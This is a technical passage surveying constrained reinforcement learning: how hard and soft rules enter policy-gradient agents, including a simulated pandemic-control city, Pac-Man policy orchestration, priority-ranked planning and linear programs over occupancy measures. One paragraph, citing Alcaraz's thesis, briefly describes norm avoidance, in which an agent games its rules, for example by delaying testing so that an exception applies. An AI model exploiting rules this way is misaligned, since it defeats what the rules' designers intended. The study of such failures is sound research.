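In the conditional gradient method, every iterate satisfies the constraints if the first one does, but the pandemic agent's scores generally don't start at their targets. Each mix closes a fraction $\gamma$ of the remaining gap, so a single mix cannot enforce the rule unless $\gamma=1$. For example, with $\gamma=0.1$, a score that starts at 0 and has a target of 1 moves to 0.1, then 0.19, then about 0.27.

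How much is left after many updates depends on how quickly $\gamma$ decays, and the paper gives no schedule for this. The following figures are not from the paper but come from multiplying the shares together, assuming nothing else changes the score.

| Step sizes | Gap left after 10 updates | After 100 updates | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0.1$ throughout | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| $\gamma=1/2,\,1/4,\,1/8,\dots$ | 29% | 29% | 29% |
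| $\gamma=2/(t+2)$, as in boosting | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0% |

Halving $\gamma$ each time closes most of the gap in the first few updates but never closes the last 29 per cent. If no single step size is 1, the gap shrinks to zero only when the step sizes add up to infinity. A designer who tunes the decay for smooth learning could easily choose a schedule whose sum is finite and not notice, because the scores would stop moving and training would appear to have converged.

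The agent makes an ordinary policy gradient update before each mix, which usually also moves the score and may move it away from the guideline's target. Suppose the target is 1 and each policy gradient update lowers the score by 0.05. With a constant $\gamma$ of 0.1, the two effects balance when the score is 0.55. With $\gamma=2/(t+2)$, the guideline's effect weakens as training goes on while the policy gradient's effect stays the same, and the distance from the target grows by about 0.017 per update. After 100 updates, the score is −0.67.

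In practice the push would not stay constant, because policy gradients shrink as an action becomes very likely or very unlikely. Still, the example shows that the two purposes of $\gamma$ conflict: decaying it helps the optimiser settle, but enforcing a rule against a constant push requires a pull that doesn't decay. Boosting under a bound avoids this problem because the gradient enters only through the linear problem and can never push the predictor out of the allowed set.

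The rule can also be looser in practice for two reasons. The program covers only the state-action pairs in $D$, so in a state the agent has not visited recently, the score depends on how the fitted functions generalise. The paper's method also lets the designers refine the network's weights by backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. If they do this after the mix, the formula does not prevent the scores from changing.

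### What a score of +1 achieves

A score exactly on target does not determine what the agent does. One of the hard guidelines in the pandemic paper gives "close the shop" a target of +1 when people are in hospital. Under the softmax formula, an action with a score of 1 has a probability of 73 per cent against a single rival with a score of 0, but only 21 per cent against ten such rivals. With ten rivals, the agent would break the rule about four times out of five while still satisfying the constraint.

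The agent can lock or unlock routes, homes, neighbourhoods, shops and workplaces, increase testing, or do nothing, so even a small map offers more than ten actions. If ten other actions each have a score of 0, the required action must have a score of about 9.2 to reach a probability of 99.9 per cent.

The rivals' scores can also drift, as in the shop example. A single rival with a score of 5 reduces the probability of an action with a score of 1 to 1.8 per cent. Raising the target does not fully solve this. If all scores share a bound $C$, as in boosting, the target can be at most $C$ and a rival can also reach $C$, so the rule cannot guarantee a probability above one half.

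A linear program could express a better rule, because it can limit differences between scores as easily as the scores themselves. The designers could require

$$\psi(s,a)\ge\psi(s,b)+m\quad\text{for every rival action } b$$

With $n$ rivals, the probability of $a$ is then at least $1/(1+n\,e^{-m})$, however the scores change. For ten rivals and $m=9.2$, this is again 99.9 per cent. The same form suits a guideline from the paper's introduction that the city should lock down shopping area A before shopping area B because closing B would do more economic harm. This rule compares two actions without setting a score for either, so the paper's program, which allows only fixed targets for single scores, cannot express it directly.

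Setting fixed targets is also hard for the people who write the rules. In their later work on bandits, Roy and colleagues use only the soft prior, and say that it is tricky for a person to specify how strong a preference should be. Their experts say only whether they prefer an option. The algorithm then sets the target to plus or minus $K^2$, where $K$ is the total number of choices, so the score never reaches the target and only the target's sign matters.

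This would not work with a linear program, which also uses the size of the target. In the music experiment with perfect advice, $K$ was 500, which makes the target 250,000. Mixing in that target once with $\gamma=0.1$ would raise a score from 0 to 25,000. The agent would then choose the preferred song practically every time, and the reward would have almost no chance of correcting a mistake. Whoever sets a hard score target has to take the softmax into account, because a target that is too small leaves the rule weak and one that is too large makes it close to irreversible.

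### The version with a multiplier

As an alternative to a solver, the pandemic paper proposes gradient descent on a Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective:

$$\mathcal L(\psi)=\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\psi(s,a)\,g(s,a)-\alpha\,\big(\psi(s,a)-\omega\big)$$

The last term applies wherever the guideline does, and $\alpha$ is the multiplier. Since $g$ is a fixed number here, the derivative with respect to a score under the guideline is

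$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\psi(s,a)}=g(s,a)-\alpha$$

The target $\omega$ no longer appears. If $\alpha$ is fixed, the guideline adds a push of the same size and direction whether the score is above, below or on the target. Suppose $g=0$, $\alpha=0.5$ and the learner uses gradient ascent with step size 1. A score that starts at 0 then moves to −0.5, −1, −1.5 and so on, whether the target is −1, +1 or −100.

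With a fixed multiplier, this "hard" version therefore controls the score less well than the soft one, whose term $-\alpha\,\text{sign}(\psi-\omega)$ reverses direction when the score crosses the target. The paper's two methods for solving the same linear program also give different results, because a solver sets $\psi^*$ exactly to $\omega$.

The target returns only if the learner also updates the multiplier, for instance by

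$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha+\beta\,(\psi-\omega)$$

where $\beta$ is a small step size. When the score is too high, $\alpha$ rises and pushes it down. When it is too low, $\alpha$ falls, below zero if necessary, since a constraint that demands equality may need a push in either direction. The two updates can be at rest only when $\psi=\omega$ and $\alpha=g$, where the multiplier exactly offsets the pull of the reward.

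Both updates are linear and undamped, so with a fixed $g$ the score keeps swinging around the target instead of settling at this point. The swings grow if the learner updates the score and the multiplier simultaneously. The paper gives no rule for updating $\alpha$, and it uses the same symbol for the weight that designers assign to a soft rule based on how much they trust its source. A reader who implemented the Lagrangian with such a fixed weight would get the constant push.

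### Constraining the probabilities directly

Most problems with score targets arise because a score affects behaviour only through its difference from the other scores. Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2021), in *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning*, constrain the probabilities instead. Designers list some states in which they know what the agent should do and specify how likely each required action must be, for instance at least 95 per cent. This leaves at most 5 per cent for all the other actions together, however many there are.

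The method builds on REINFORCE, an early policy gradient algorithm. REINFORCE runs a whole episode and computes the return $G$ of each step, the discounted total of the rewards that followed it. It then changes the weights of the policy network to make actions with high returns more likely. A change made for one state also affects others, since they share weights. To meet a constraint, the designers need to know in advance how an update will change the action probabilities in the states on their list.

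The neural tangent kernel provides this prediction. For two state-action pairs $i$ and $j$, the kernel $\Theta_{ij}$ measures how similarly their probabilities respond to changes in the network's weights. It is the inner product of the two gradients. If the kernel is large, an update that makes action $j$ more likely in its state also makes action $i$ more likely in its own. In a very wide network that learns very slowly, the kernel barely changes during an update, so the change in each probability is approximately a linear function of the returns:

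$$\Delta\pi_i\approx\sum_j\Theta_{ij}\,\frac{G_j}{\pi_j}$$

Varga and colleagues then add the state-action pairs on the designers' list to the episode, as if the agent had just experienced them, and solve for the returns these pairs would need to bring the probabilities to the required values. If the designers prescribe exact probabilities, each constraint adds one linear equation and one unknown return. Varga and colleagues conclude that the system has a single solution, though this also requires the equations to be independent. If two nearly identical states had different required probabilities, the returns would be enormous or there would be no solution.

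If the designers prescribe minimum probabilities, many sets of returns may meet them. The method uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, so that the constraints disturb the learning as little as possible. Finding this set means solving a quadratic program, which has linear constraints like a linear program but minimises a sum of squares. The agent then makes an ordinary REINFORCE update on the real and invented experiences together.

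Suppose, in a made-up case with one constraint, that an action has a probability of 0.5 and must reach 0.95, the episode alone would lower it by 0.03, and the kernel of the pair with itself is 0.01. The invented experience has to raise the probability by 0.48, so its return must be $0.48\times0.5/0.01=24$. Once the probability is at 0.95, an episode that would lower it by 0.01 needs a return of only 0.95. The correction is therefore much larger while the rule is broken than when it only has to be maintained. In the guideline program, by contrast, each mix closes a fixed share $\gamma$ of the gap, regardless of how the reward is changing the policy.

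#### Results on two control tasks

Varga and colleagues tested the method on two standard simulations, using a network with 5,000 units in its hidden layer. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The researchers chose nine cart positions and, for each, one state with the pole leaning right and one with it leaning left. In each of these 18 states, the agent had to have at least a 95 per cent probability of pushing towards the side where the pole leaned. It learned to balance the pole within a few episodes. According to the paper, the agents generally satisfied their constraints after two or three episodes.

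Much of this speed comes from the rules themselves. Pushing the cart under the falling pole is nearly the whole solution to Cartpole, so an agent that obeys the 18 constraints has little left to learn. The researchers acknowledge that the task is simple and that their choice of constraints contributed to the result.

In Lunar Lander, a harder test, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently on a pad. The researchers imposed 11 constraints, such as firing the main engine when the craft falls too fast near the ground. The agent soon landed successfully, but after 500 episodes its average score was just below the pass mark of 200. An unconstrained agent using a different algorithm, double deep Q-learning, took about ten times as long and ended with a slightly higher score. The constrained agent cannot improve on the rules in the states they cover, so imperfect rules can limit its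 final performance.

#### Where the constraints fail

The agent begins with a random policy and violates the constraints for the first few episodes, until the updates take effect. These episodes also need the largest returns. The prediction assumes small changes, and Varga and colleagues warn that large returns can make it inaccurate and the learning unstable. They report a prediction error of about 0.05 per cent, but measured it on an agent without constraints, which never had to handle such returns. While the constraints are unmet, the invented experiences also outweigh the real ones, so the agent learns little from the latter.

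An agent can meet a constraint in full and still sometimes take the wrong action. If it has a 5 per cent chance of doing so on each visit to a constrained state, the chance of at least one wrong action in 20 visits is 64 per cent. A stricter limit would reduce that chance, but the method cannot set a probability of exactly zero, because its equations divide by the probabilities.

Like the guideline program, the quadratic program can have no solution when its constraints conflict. The paper suggests adding slack variables, which allow a constraint to be violated for a penalty, but notes that this turns the hard constraints into soft ones.

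The constraints hold only at the listed points. If the policy is smooth, the agent will behave similarly in nearby states, and a coarse grid was enough for Cartpole. But the lander has six continuous state variables, and a grid with just ten values for each would have a million points. The time to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of constraints, so a grid of this size is infeasible.

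The researchers also let the algorithm choose one point per region before each update, which covers whole regions with less computation. In one variant, this is the point where the policy deviates most from the rule. In a Cartpole demonstration, they prescribed arbitrary actions in four circular regions, and by the ninth episode the agent complied in the region they tracked. The rules were unrelated to balancing the pole, and the resulting policy balanced it poorly.

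## Hard and soft rules in one agent

A hard rule and a soft rule can require opposite actions from the same agent. *Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients for Adaptive Pandemic Control* gives an example in a simulated city, with a soft rule to keep shops open and a hard rule to close them when people are in hospital.

### The simulated city

The simulator models a small city of homes, workplaces, shops and hospitals connected by routes. People travel to work and shop near home. Infection spreads between them according to the SIR model, a standard epidemic model in which each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. The agent acts as the city government and can impose or lift lockdowns and increase testing by 10 per cent at a time.

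The paper first describes the reward as fewer deaths and later, for the main experiment, as fewer infections. Neither counts the economic harm of closing a shop, although the stated aim is to balance public health against the economy. Only the soft rule represents the economy, so the data that can outweigh it cover only health. More simulator runs can show how many infections a closure prevents, but not what it costs the shopkeeper. The paper describes the rule's weight $\alpha$ as confidence in the rule, but here it works more like a penalty on closures.

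Because testing is limited, the agent does not know the true number of infections. Instead, it counts how many people, homes and shops fit logical descriptions found by a search program, such as "a person lives in a neighbourhood on the same route as a shop". It also uses the history of the outbreak to make choices, by comparing the latest count with earlier ones. Without this history, it scored about 10 per cent lower on average in evaluation.

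### Two rules about the same shop

The agent first learns from the simulator alone and then has to adapt to the rules. The soft rule sets a target of −1 for closing an open shop, with $\alpha=1$. The hard rule sets a target of +1 for the same action if people are in hospital, because beds are then scarce and infections spread in shops. In the paper, the hard rule is meant for times when many people are in hospital, but its formal condition seems to require only one patient. If so, both rules apply to nearly every open shop during an epidemic.

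Each update of the combined agent starts with a policy gradient step that includes the soft rule's term. The linear program then sets the score of closing to +1 wherever the hard rule applies, and the agent moves its scores a fraction $\gamma$ of the way to the program's solution. The soft rule's term is also in the program's objective, but there it affects only the scores that no hard rule fixes, so for a shop under both rules the program returns +1 however strong the soft rule is. The soft rule can still override the hard one, because the agent moves only part of the way to +1 and the next policy gradient step pushes the score down again.

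### What the experiment measured

The paper compares agents after 20, 50 and 100 trajectories (simulator runs). It reports the share of test cases in which an agent's action matched that of the "real MDP", the true decision model, which the evaluators know. The baseline combines the advice-counting method of Odom and colleagues with policy gradients.

| Agent | 20 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
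| No rules | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Soft only | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Hard only | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hard and soft combined | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Baseline, one kind of advice | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Baseline, both rules | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Rules help most when agents have little experience. After 20 runs, the agents that use rules in only one way agree with the true model about twice as often as the agent without rules. The combined agent starts equally well but does not improve, and after 100 runs it is 10 points behind the hard-only agent.

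This gap does not necessarily mean that combining hard and soft rules is harmful. The paper introduces the hospital rule only for the combined setting, so the hard-only agent apparently had only the rule against closing shops, which the linear program imposed. If so, the combined agent differs both in how it enforces rules and in having a second rule that contradicts the first.

With both rules, the baseline does little better than an agent without rules, because its advice for and against closing has equal weight and cancels out. The advice cancels only where both rules apply, so the loss of nearly the whole benefit is consistent with a single patient being enough to trigger the hospital rule. The comparison also favours the combined agent, because the baseline uses equal weights even though the soft method allows unequal ones. An agent with two soft rules, weighted 2 for closing and 1 against,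 would still have preferred closing. The paper does not test such an agent, so its results do not show that a hard rule was needed to avoid the cancellation.

The results also do not show whether the combined agent obeyed its hard rule, because the test measures agreement with the true model, not compliance. The paper does not explain whether the true model includes the rules. If it doesn't, an agent that closes a shop as the rule requires loses a point whenever the model gives a different action. If it does, an agent that scores 0.85 still disagrees with the model in 15 per cent of cases, and it could have broken the hard rule in all of them. The paper also does not report the number of repetitions or any measure of spread, so small differences, such as 0.80 against 0.79, mean little.

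In a second experiment, some people depart from their routines, for example to attend a rally. The experiment measured how long an agent takes to agree with the true model in at least 75 per cent of cases. This took 3, 2 and 1 units of time with soft weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively, and 2 units with the hard method. The combined agent was not tested. According to the paper, adding a rule may do more harm than good when an event passes quickly, because the change in policy also affects what happens later.

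### Which rule wins

The paper does not report which rule prevails, but its formulas allow an estimate. The following calculation is not from the paper and simplifies the agent. Suppose that the soft rule lowers the score of closing by 0.1 at each update and that nothing else affects it. The hard rule then moves the score a fraction $\gamma$ of the way to +1:

$$\psi\leftarrow(1-\gamma)(\psi-0.1)+\gamma$$

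The score stops changing when

$$\psi=1-\frac{0.1\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

The last column gives the probability of closing the shop when the only alternative has a score of 0.

| $\gamma$ | Final score | Probability of closing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.05 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 0.01 | about −1 | about 27% |

In the last row, the formula alone would give −8.9, but the soft rule reverses direction at its target, so the score stays close to −1. The two rules balance when $\gamma$ is 1/11, or about 0.09. The designers reduce $\gamma$ as learning progresses, so the hard rule dominates early in training and the soft rule dominates later, without any change to the rules or their weights.

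In the actual method, the soft push also depends on the action value and the probability of closing, so it weakens as closing becomes rare. If the push is 0.2 times that probability (0.1 at even odds), the score for $\gamma=0.05$ settles at about −0.47 instead of −0.9. The soft rule still outweighs the hard one as $\gamma$ approaches zero. This might contribute to the combined agent's flat results, but we can't check without the schedule for $\gamma$.

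Designers could preserve the hard rule's priority by shrinking the soft push along with $\gamma$. If the push is always $\gamma/5$, the final score stays between 0.8 and 0.9 as $\gamma$ falls from 0.5 towards zero. They could also switch off the soft rule wherever a hard rule applies. The paper's alternative to the solver is a Lagrangian, but with a fixed multiplier it would not help, because at best the stronger of the two pushes would decide the agent's behaviour.

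### A learned switch between two policies

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, keep the rule and the reward in separate policies. They tested this in the video game Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. After eating a special capsule, the player can also eat ghosts for 200 points each. The agent was not supposed to eat ghosts, but it had to learn this rule from examples.

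One policy learned to score as many points as possible. For the other, cautious policy, the researchers used 100 demonstrations by a player that avoided eating ghosts but made a random move 3 per cent of the time. From these they inferred a second reward function, with a large penalty for eating ghosts, and trained the policy on it. The reward-seeking policy scored 1,676 on average, and the cautious one scored 1,269 while eating 0.03 ghosts per game. The maximum score without eating ghosts is 1,370.

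A third component, the orchestrator, picks one of the two policies at every step. It is a contextual bandit whose only information about the game is the distance to the nearest ghost that the player can eat. After each step it receives

$$\lambda\,U_C+(1-\lambda)\,U_R$$

where $U_C$ is the immediate reward under the inferred function plus the discounted value of the next state, and $U_R$ is the same quantity for the game's own points. Here $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses, not a Lagrange multiplier.

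The agent's behavior changes abruptly as the weight increases. It eats many ghosts up to $\lambda=0.215$ and almost none above 0.22. This threshold is roughly where the penalty for eating a ghost balances the points gained. After the researchers' rescaling, the penalty is about 930 and a ghost is worth 200 points, so the two balance when $930\lambda=200(1-\lambda)$, or at $\lambda\approx0.18$. The orchestrator also counts the value of later states, which may explain why the observed threshold is higher. If ghosts were worth more points, the user would need a larger $\lambda$ to enforce the same rule.

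For moderate values of $\lambda$, the orchestrator learned to use the reward-seeking policy until the player ate a capsule, then the cautious one until the ghosts were dangerous again. An observer can always see which policy is in use, but it is harder to tell which aim is guiding a single policy that has learned both. However, the rule is not guaranteed to take priority, and the orchestrator has to try both policies during training. The separation works well in Pac-Man because the rule matters only for short periods. If a single hospital patient triggers the closure rule, a pandemic agent could seldom ignore the rule.

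### An explicit order of priority

Designers can also rank the rules instead of weighting them. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) does this with TierCEM, a planner that generates many possible plans, selects the best and generates new ones similar to those. TierCEM first discards the plans that break the most important rule, then those that break the second, and so on. If none of the remaining plans satisfies the next rule, it selects those that come closest. Better compliance with a lower rule can never make up for breaking a higher one that some available plan satisfies.

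In one test, the planner had to reach a goal along a lane that ran through a forbidden area, so it had to leave the lane or cross the area. The researchers made 20 runs with each order of priority. A planner that gave both rules the same weight reached the goal every time but broke the higher-priority rule in all 20 runs when avoiding the area came first, and in 11 of 20 when staying in the lane came first. TierCEM reached the goal every time and never broke the higher-priority rule. A planner with weights of 0.5 and 0.02 did as well as TierCEM, but the researchers had to tune the weights and swap them when the priorities changed.

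The task must also be ranked along with the rules. When both rules ranked above progress towards the goal, TierCEM could satisfy them by standing still. A pandemic agent whose highest-ranked rule is a strict ban on closures could likewise comply by doing nothing while infections rose. TierCEM chooses plans by predicting their results and does not train a policy, so an agent that learns by policy gradient would need another way to apply the ranking.

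Instead of ranking the two shop rules, a designer can make one an exception to the other, as in "keep shops open unless people are in hospital". In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a separate reasoning system decides whether a norm applies in the current situation by weighing arguments from different stakeholders. The thesis also describes norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the norms much as agents exploit flaws in a reward. For instance, an agent that gains from closing shops could delay testing until somebody is in hospital and the exception applies.

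### Choosing among rules that may be wrong

All these designs assume that the rules should be followed. In *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2021) instead ask experts for several possible rules, any of which may be wrong, and let the agent choose among them based on experience. Each rule lists the actions that the agent may take in each state. For example, an expert might want a film service to recommend varied genres but not know whether that means two or three genres in the last five films.

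The algorithm trains one learner for each rule and can include another without any restrictions. Before each episode it selects the learner with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_l+\sqrt{\frac{\log h}{n_l}}$$

where $\hat\mu_l$ is the learner's average return so far, $n_l$ is how often the algorithm has selected it, and $h$ is the number of episodes. The second term favours learners with little experience. The selected learner obeys its own rule throughout the episode, and the others can learn from the results.

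The algorithm removes a learner when its value estimates have stopped changing much and another learner has a higher average return. It does this only if a less restricted learner remains that allows everything the removed one did, so a mistaken removal never makes a good policy unavailable, though finding it may take longer.

Mu and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks. The last two columns show how many episodes two other methods needed to reach 90 per cent of the best observed return, as a multiple of the number the algorithm needed.

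| Task | Candidate rules | No rules | Selection without removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra exercises | 13 | over 20 | 3.0 |
| Film recommendations | 12 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| HIV treatment | 7 | 5.5 | 27 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The algebra task gives the learner 51 exercises to choose from, so rules about which skills come first save a lot of exploration. The HIV rules came from the best treatments for three other groups of patients, and for the new group every rule was worse than having none. The algorithm still reached 90 per cent of the best return sooner than the unrestricted learner, presumably because the treatments were close enough to be useful at the start. When it could not remove rules, it kept returning to poor ones for much longer.

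Each rule is hard within an episode but can be discarded during training, and the reward always determines whether it is kept. Mu and colleagues distinguish their rules from safety constraints for this reason. If the pandemic agent used this method with a reward based only on infections, it would probably discard the rule that keeps shops open, because the reward includes no benefit from open shops.

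### An editable knowledge graph

Sheth, who worked on the pandemic study, later proposed a stricter division between hard and soft rules. In *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026) store the rules outside the policy in a knowledge graph, a database of objects and the relations between them. The graph contains hard constraints, soft preferences and rules about when an action is applicable, and people can edit it without retraining the agent.

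The agent first removes every action that a hard constraint forbids and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a constraint forbids the first, the other two get 0.75 and 0.25. Preferences then influence the choice among the allowed actions through the reward

$$r_G(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,c_P(s,a)$$

where $c_P$ is the cost of going against a preference and $\lambda$ is its weight. For a shop under both pandemic rules, the hard one would forbid every action except closing the shop, so the preference for keeping it open would have no effect at any weight. If two hard constraints conflict, however, they may forbid every action, and the formula then has no probabilities left to rescale.

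A new hard constraint changes the allowed actions at the next step, but a new preference changes only the reward immediately, and a policy that has already been trained does not necessarily change with it. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore suggest reweighting the allowed actions directly or training the policy a limited amount further.

The position paper presents the design without experiments and identifies a risk that the symbols in the graph may not match what the agent observes. For example, if the agent's sensors cannot distinguish fragile items from others, a rule against gripping fragile items too hard may have no effect or may block the wrong actions.

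Blocking actions during training can also reduce what the agent learns. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) tested agents whose rules allowed only one action in any situation the rules covered. That action then has a probability of 1, so its log-probability is fixed at zero and the step adds nothing to the policy gradient. This happened on 36.7 to 74.4 per cent of training steps. The agents also derived new rules from their own behaviour every 50 episodes, so actions that the old rules had forced became evidence for keeping those rules.

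People write the knowledge graph's rules, which avoids this circularity. But if someone later deletes a rule, the gap in learning remains. Khandelwal and colleagues expect an agent to perform worse in situations it has rarely explored, and they propose to measure how quickly it recovers with a fixed amount of further training.

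## Limits on expected totals and the linear program that solves them

Unlike the guidelines so far, which concern single actions in given states, some requirements concern a total, such as the earlier limit of one expected closure per week. If the agent's task is small and fully known, a linear program can find the best policy under such a limit. Its variables are frequencies instead of scores.

### Frequencies as variables

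Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if it goes through a door on its first step and presses a button on its second. If it goes through the door with probability $x$ and, once inside, presses the button with probability $y$, its expected reward is $xy$. A linear program cannot maximise a product of two variables, but it can use the probability that the agent is inside and presses the button as a single variable. The expected reward is linear in that variable.

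The occupancy measure collects all numbers of this kind. For an episode of $H$ steps, $q_h(s,a)$ is the probability that at step $h$ the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give the linear program for a CMDP, which they credit to earlier work by Eitan Altman. With a reward to maximise and one cost limit $d$, it is

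$$\max_q\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le d$$

$$\sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mu(s),\qquad\sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}p_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\ \text{ for } h>1,\qquad q\ge0$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $p_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after taking action $a'$ in state $s'$. The equations in the second line, called flow constraints, require the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there. Without them, the solution could put all its weight on the state with the highest reward, however hard that state is to reach. Each further cost limit adds an inequality.

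Every policy produces frequencies that satisfy the flow constraints, and any frequencies that satisfy them come from a policy:

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_b q_h(s,b)}$$

For example, if the agent is in some state at step 3 with probability 0.5, and the variable for "close" in that state is 0.1, the policy closes the shop there 20 per cent of the time. The frequencies at each step add up to 1, so the program here is always bounded, unlike the guideline program as printed in the pandemic paper. The program here has a solution whenever some policy meets the limit.

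### From tables to neural networks

The program has one variable for each combination of state, action and step, and it needs the transition probabilities. If the state records only which of ten shops are open, there are 1,024 states. With 100 shops, there are more than $10^{30}$. Infinitely many states would require infinitely many variables, so *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* develops finite approximations.

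A neural network can handle far more states because they all share its weights, but this sharing also prevents it from setting each frequency separately. Yu, Yang and colleagues, in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), point out that the expected reward and expected cost are then nonconvex functions of the weights. Any mixture of two occupancy measures that meet the limit also meets it, but averaging the weights of two networks that meet the limit can produce a network that exceeds it.

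Yu and colleagues replace both functions with quadratic approximations, solve the resulting convex problem and move the weights part of the way to its solution. If the approximate problem has no solution, they relax the limit just enough to give it one. The weights converge to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, although a better policy may exist elsewhere. Both the first policy and later ones may exceed the limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues write in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) that practitioners usually prefer primal-dual methods for large problems because these methods are efficient and work with many kinds of policy.

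### A choice between fast and slow

A one-state example shows what the linear program can do that a fixed penalty cannot. At each step, a machine runs either fast, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or slow, with a reward of 0.4 and no cost. The expected cost per step must be at most 0.2.

If the machine runs fast with probability $x$, its expected reward is $0.4+0.6x$ and its expected cost is $x$. The solution to the linear program is therefore $x=0.2$, the highest value the limit allows, which gives an expected reward of 0.52. The limit's multiplier is 0.6, the extra expected reward per unit increase in the limit. For instance, raising the limit to 0.21 would increase the expected reward to 0.526.

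Suppose the designers drop the limit and subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. Running fast is then worth $1-\lambda$ and running slow is worth 0.4.

| Method | Probability of fast | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.59 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty of 0.60 | any | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Penalty of 0.61 | 0% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Linear program | 20% | 0.52 | 0.2 |

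No fixed penalty makes the linear program's solution the only optimal policy. At a penalty of exactly 0.6, the two actions are equally good, so the policy gradient is zero and the agent keeps whatever mixture it started with.

The best policy here has to randomise, because the only non-random choice that meets the limit is to run slow all the time. The number of limits determines how much randomness a policy may need. An optimal corner of the linear program has no more positive variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be nonnegative. The program for long-run averages or discounted totals has one flow constraint per state and one constraint per limit. Each visited state needs at least one action, which leaves at most one extra action per limit. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves this bound for discounted totals even when the number of states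 is infinite. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that with $K$ limits the agent never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states.

Like the weekly limit on closures, this one applies only to the average. Over ten steps it allows an expected total cost of 2, but the randomising machine runs fast three or more times in 32 per cent of ten-step trials. A machine that runs fast on every fifth step would earn the same on average and cost exactly 2 every time, though its choice would depend on the step number as well as the state. In most tasks the cost also depends on chance events outside the agent's control, so a fixed schedule cannot remove all the variation. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes limits on expected cost as insufficient for problems such as avoiding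 collisions, where one violation can be catastrophic.

### Learning the model with optimism

If the costs and transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to estimate them from experience. Efroni and colleagues' algorithm OptCMDP records the costs of each action in each state and how often it led to each next state. Before every episode, it computes a range of plausible values for each cost and transition probability, and these ranges narrow as data accumulate. It then solves the linear program using the values in these ranges that are most favourable to the agent, and follows the resulting policy for one episode.

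With high probability, this optimism keeps the truly best policy among the allowed ones, so the program has a solution whenever the real problem does. It also leads the agent to try actions whose costs are still uncertain. But it makes the agent underestimate costs. Suppose the machine's operator does not know what running fast costs. If the lowest plausible value is 0.1 at the start, the program always runs the machine fast. At 0.5, it runs the machine fast 40 per cent of the time, and the true expected cost is 0.4, twice the limit. Once the lowest plausible value has risen to 0.9, the machine runs fast 22 per cent of the time.

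Choosing the transition probabilities as well as the policy would again multiply two unknowns. OptCMDP avoids this by using a variable for each combination of state, action and next state, so the program grows with the square of the number of states. A second version, OptCMDP-bonus, returns the program to its original size by using the average transition probabilities, and compensates by subtracting a larger amount from the estimated costs.

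Efroni and colleagues bound the strong violation, which adds up the excess over the limit in every episode and gives no credit for episodes below it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where the designers choose $\delta$, the total over $K$ episodes is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{S\,\mathcal N H^4K}+(\sqrt{\mathcal N}+H)\,H^2SA$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\mathcal N$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. The total may keep growing, but the average per episode shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt K$. The multiplier methods in the same paper have only a weaker guarantee, in which episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it.

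The guarantee becomes informative only after many episodes. With ten states, two actions, five steps and $\mathcal N=10$, the bound is about $250\sqrt K+4{,}100$, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. The costs of one episode add up to at most 5, so the total violation over $K$ episodes can't exceed $5K$, and the bound is larger than that for roughly the first 4,000 episodes. For OptCMDP-bonus, the second term is about 7.5 million, which raises the figure to about 1.6 million episodes. These are worst-case bounds, and actual violations may be much smaller.

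### AlwaysSafe

A bound on total violations does little for an agent that learns in the real world and must never exceed the limit. For this case, *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) assumes that the designers already know the part of the model that matters for safety. For example, if a robot's arm can overheat, the designers need to know how recent movements affect its temperature, but not where the robot should put things. The agent still has to learn the rewards and the rest of the model.

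The safety model merges states that have the same costs and the same safety-relevant transitions. The linear program has two sets of frequencies, one for the full states, based on optimistic estimates, and one for the merged states, based on the known safety model. The frequency of a merged state must equal the sum of the frequencies of the full states it contains, and the cost limit applies to the merged frequencies.

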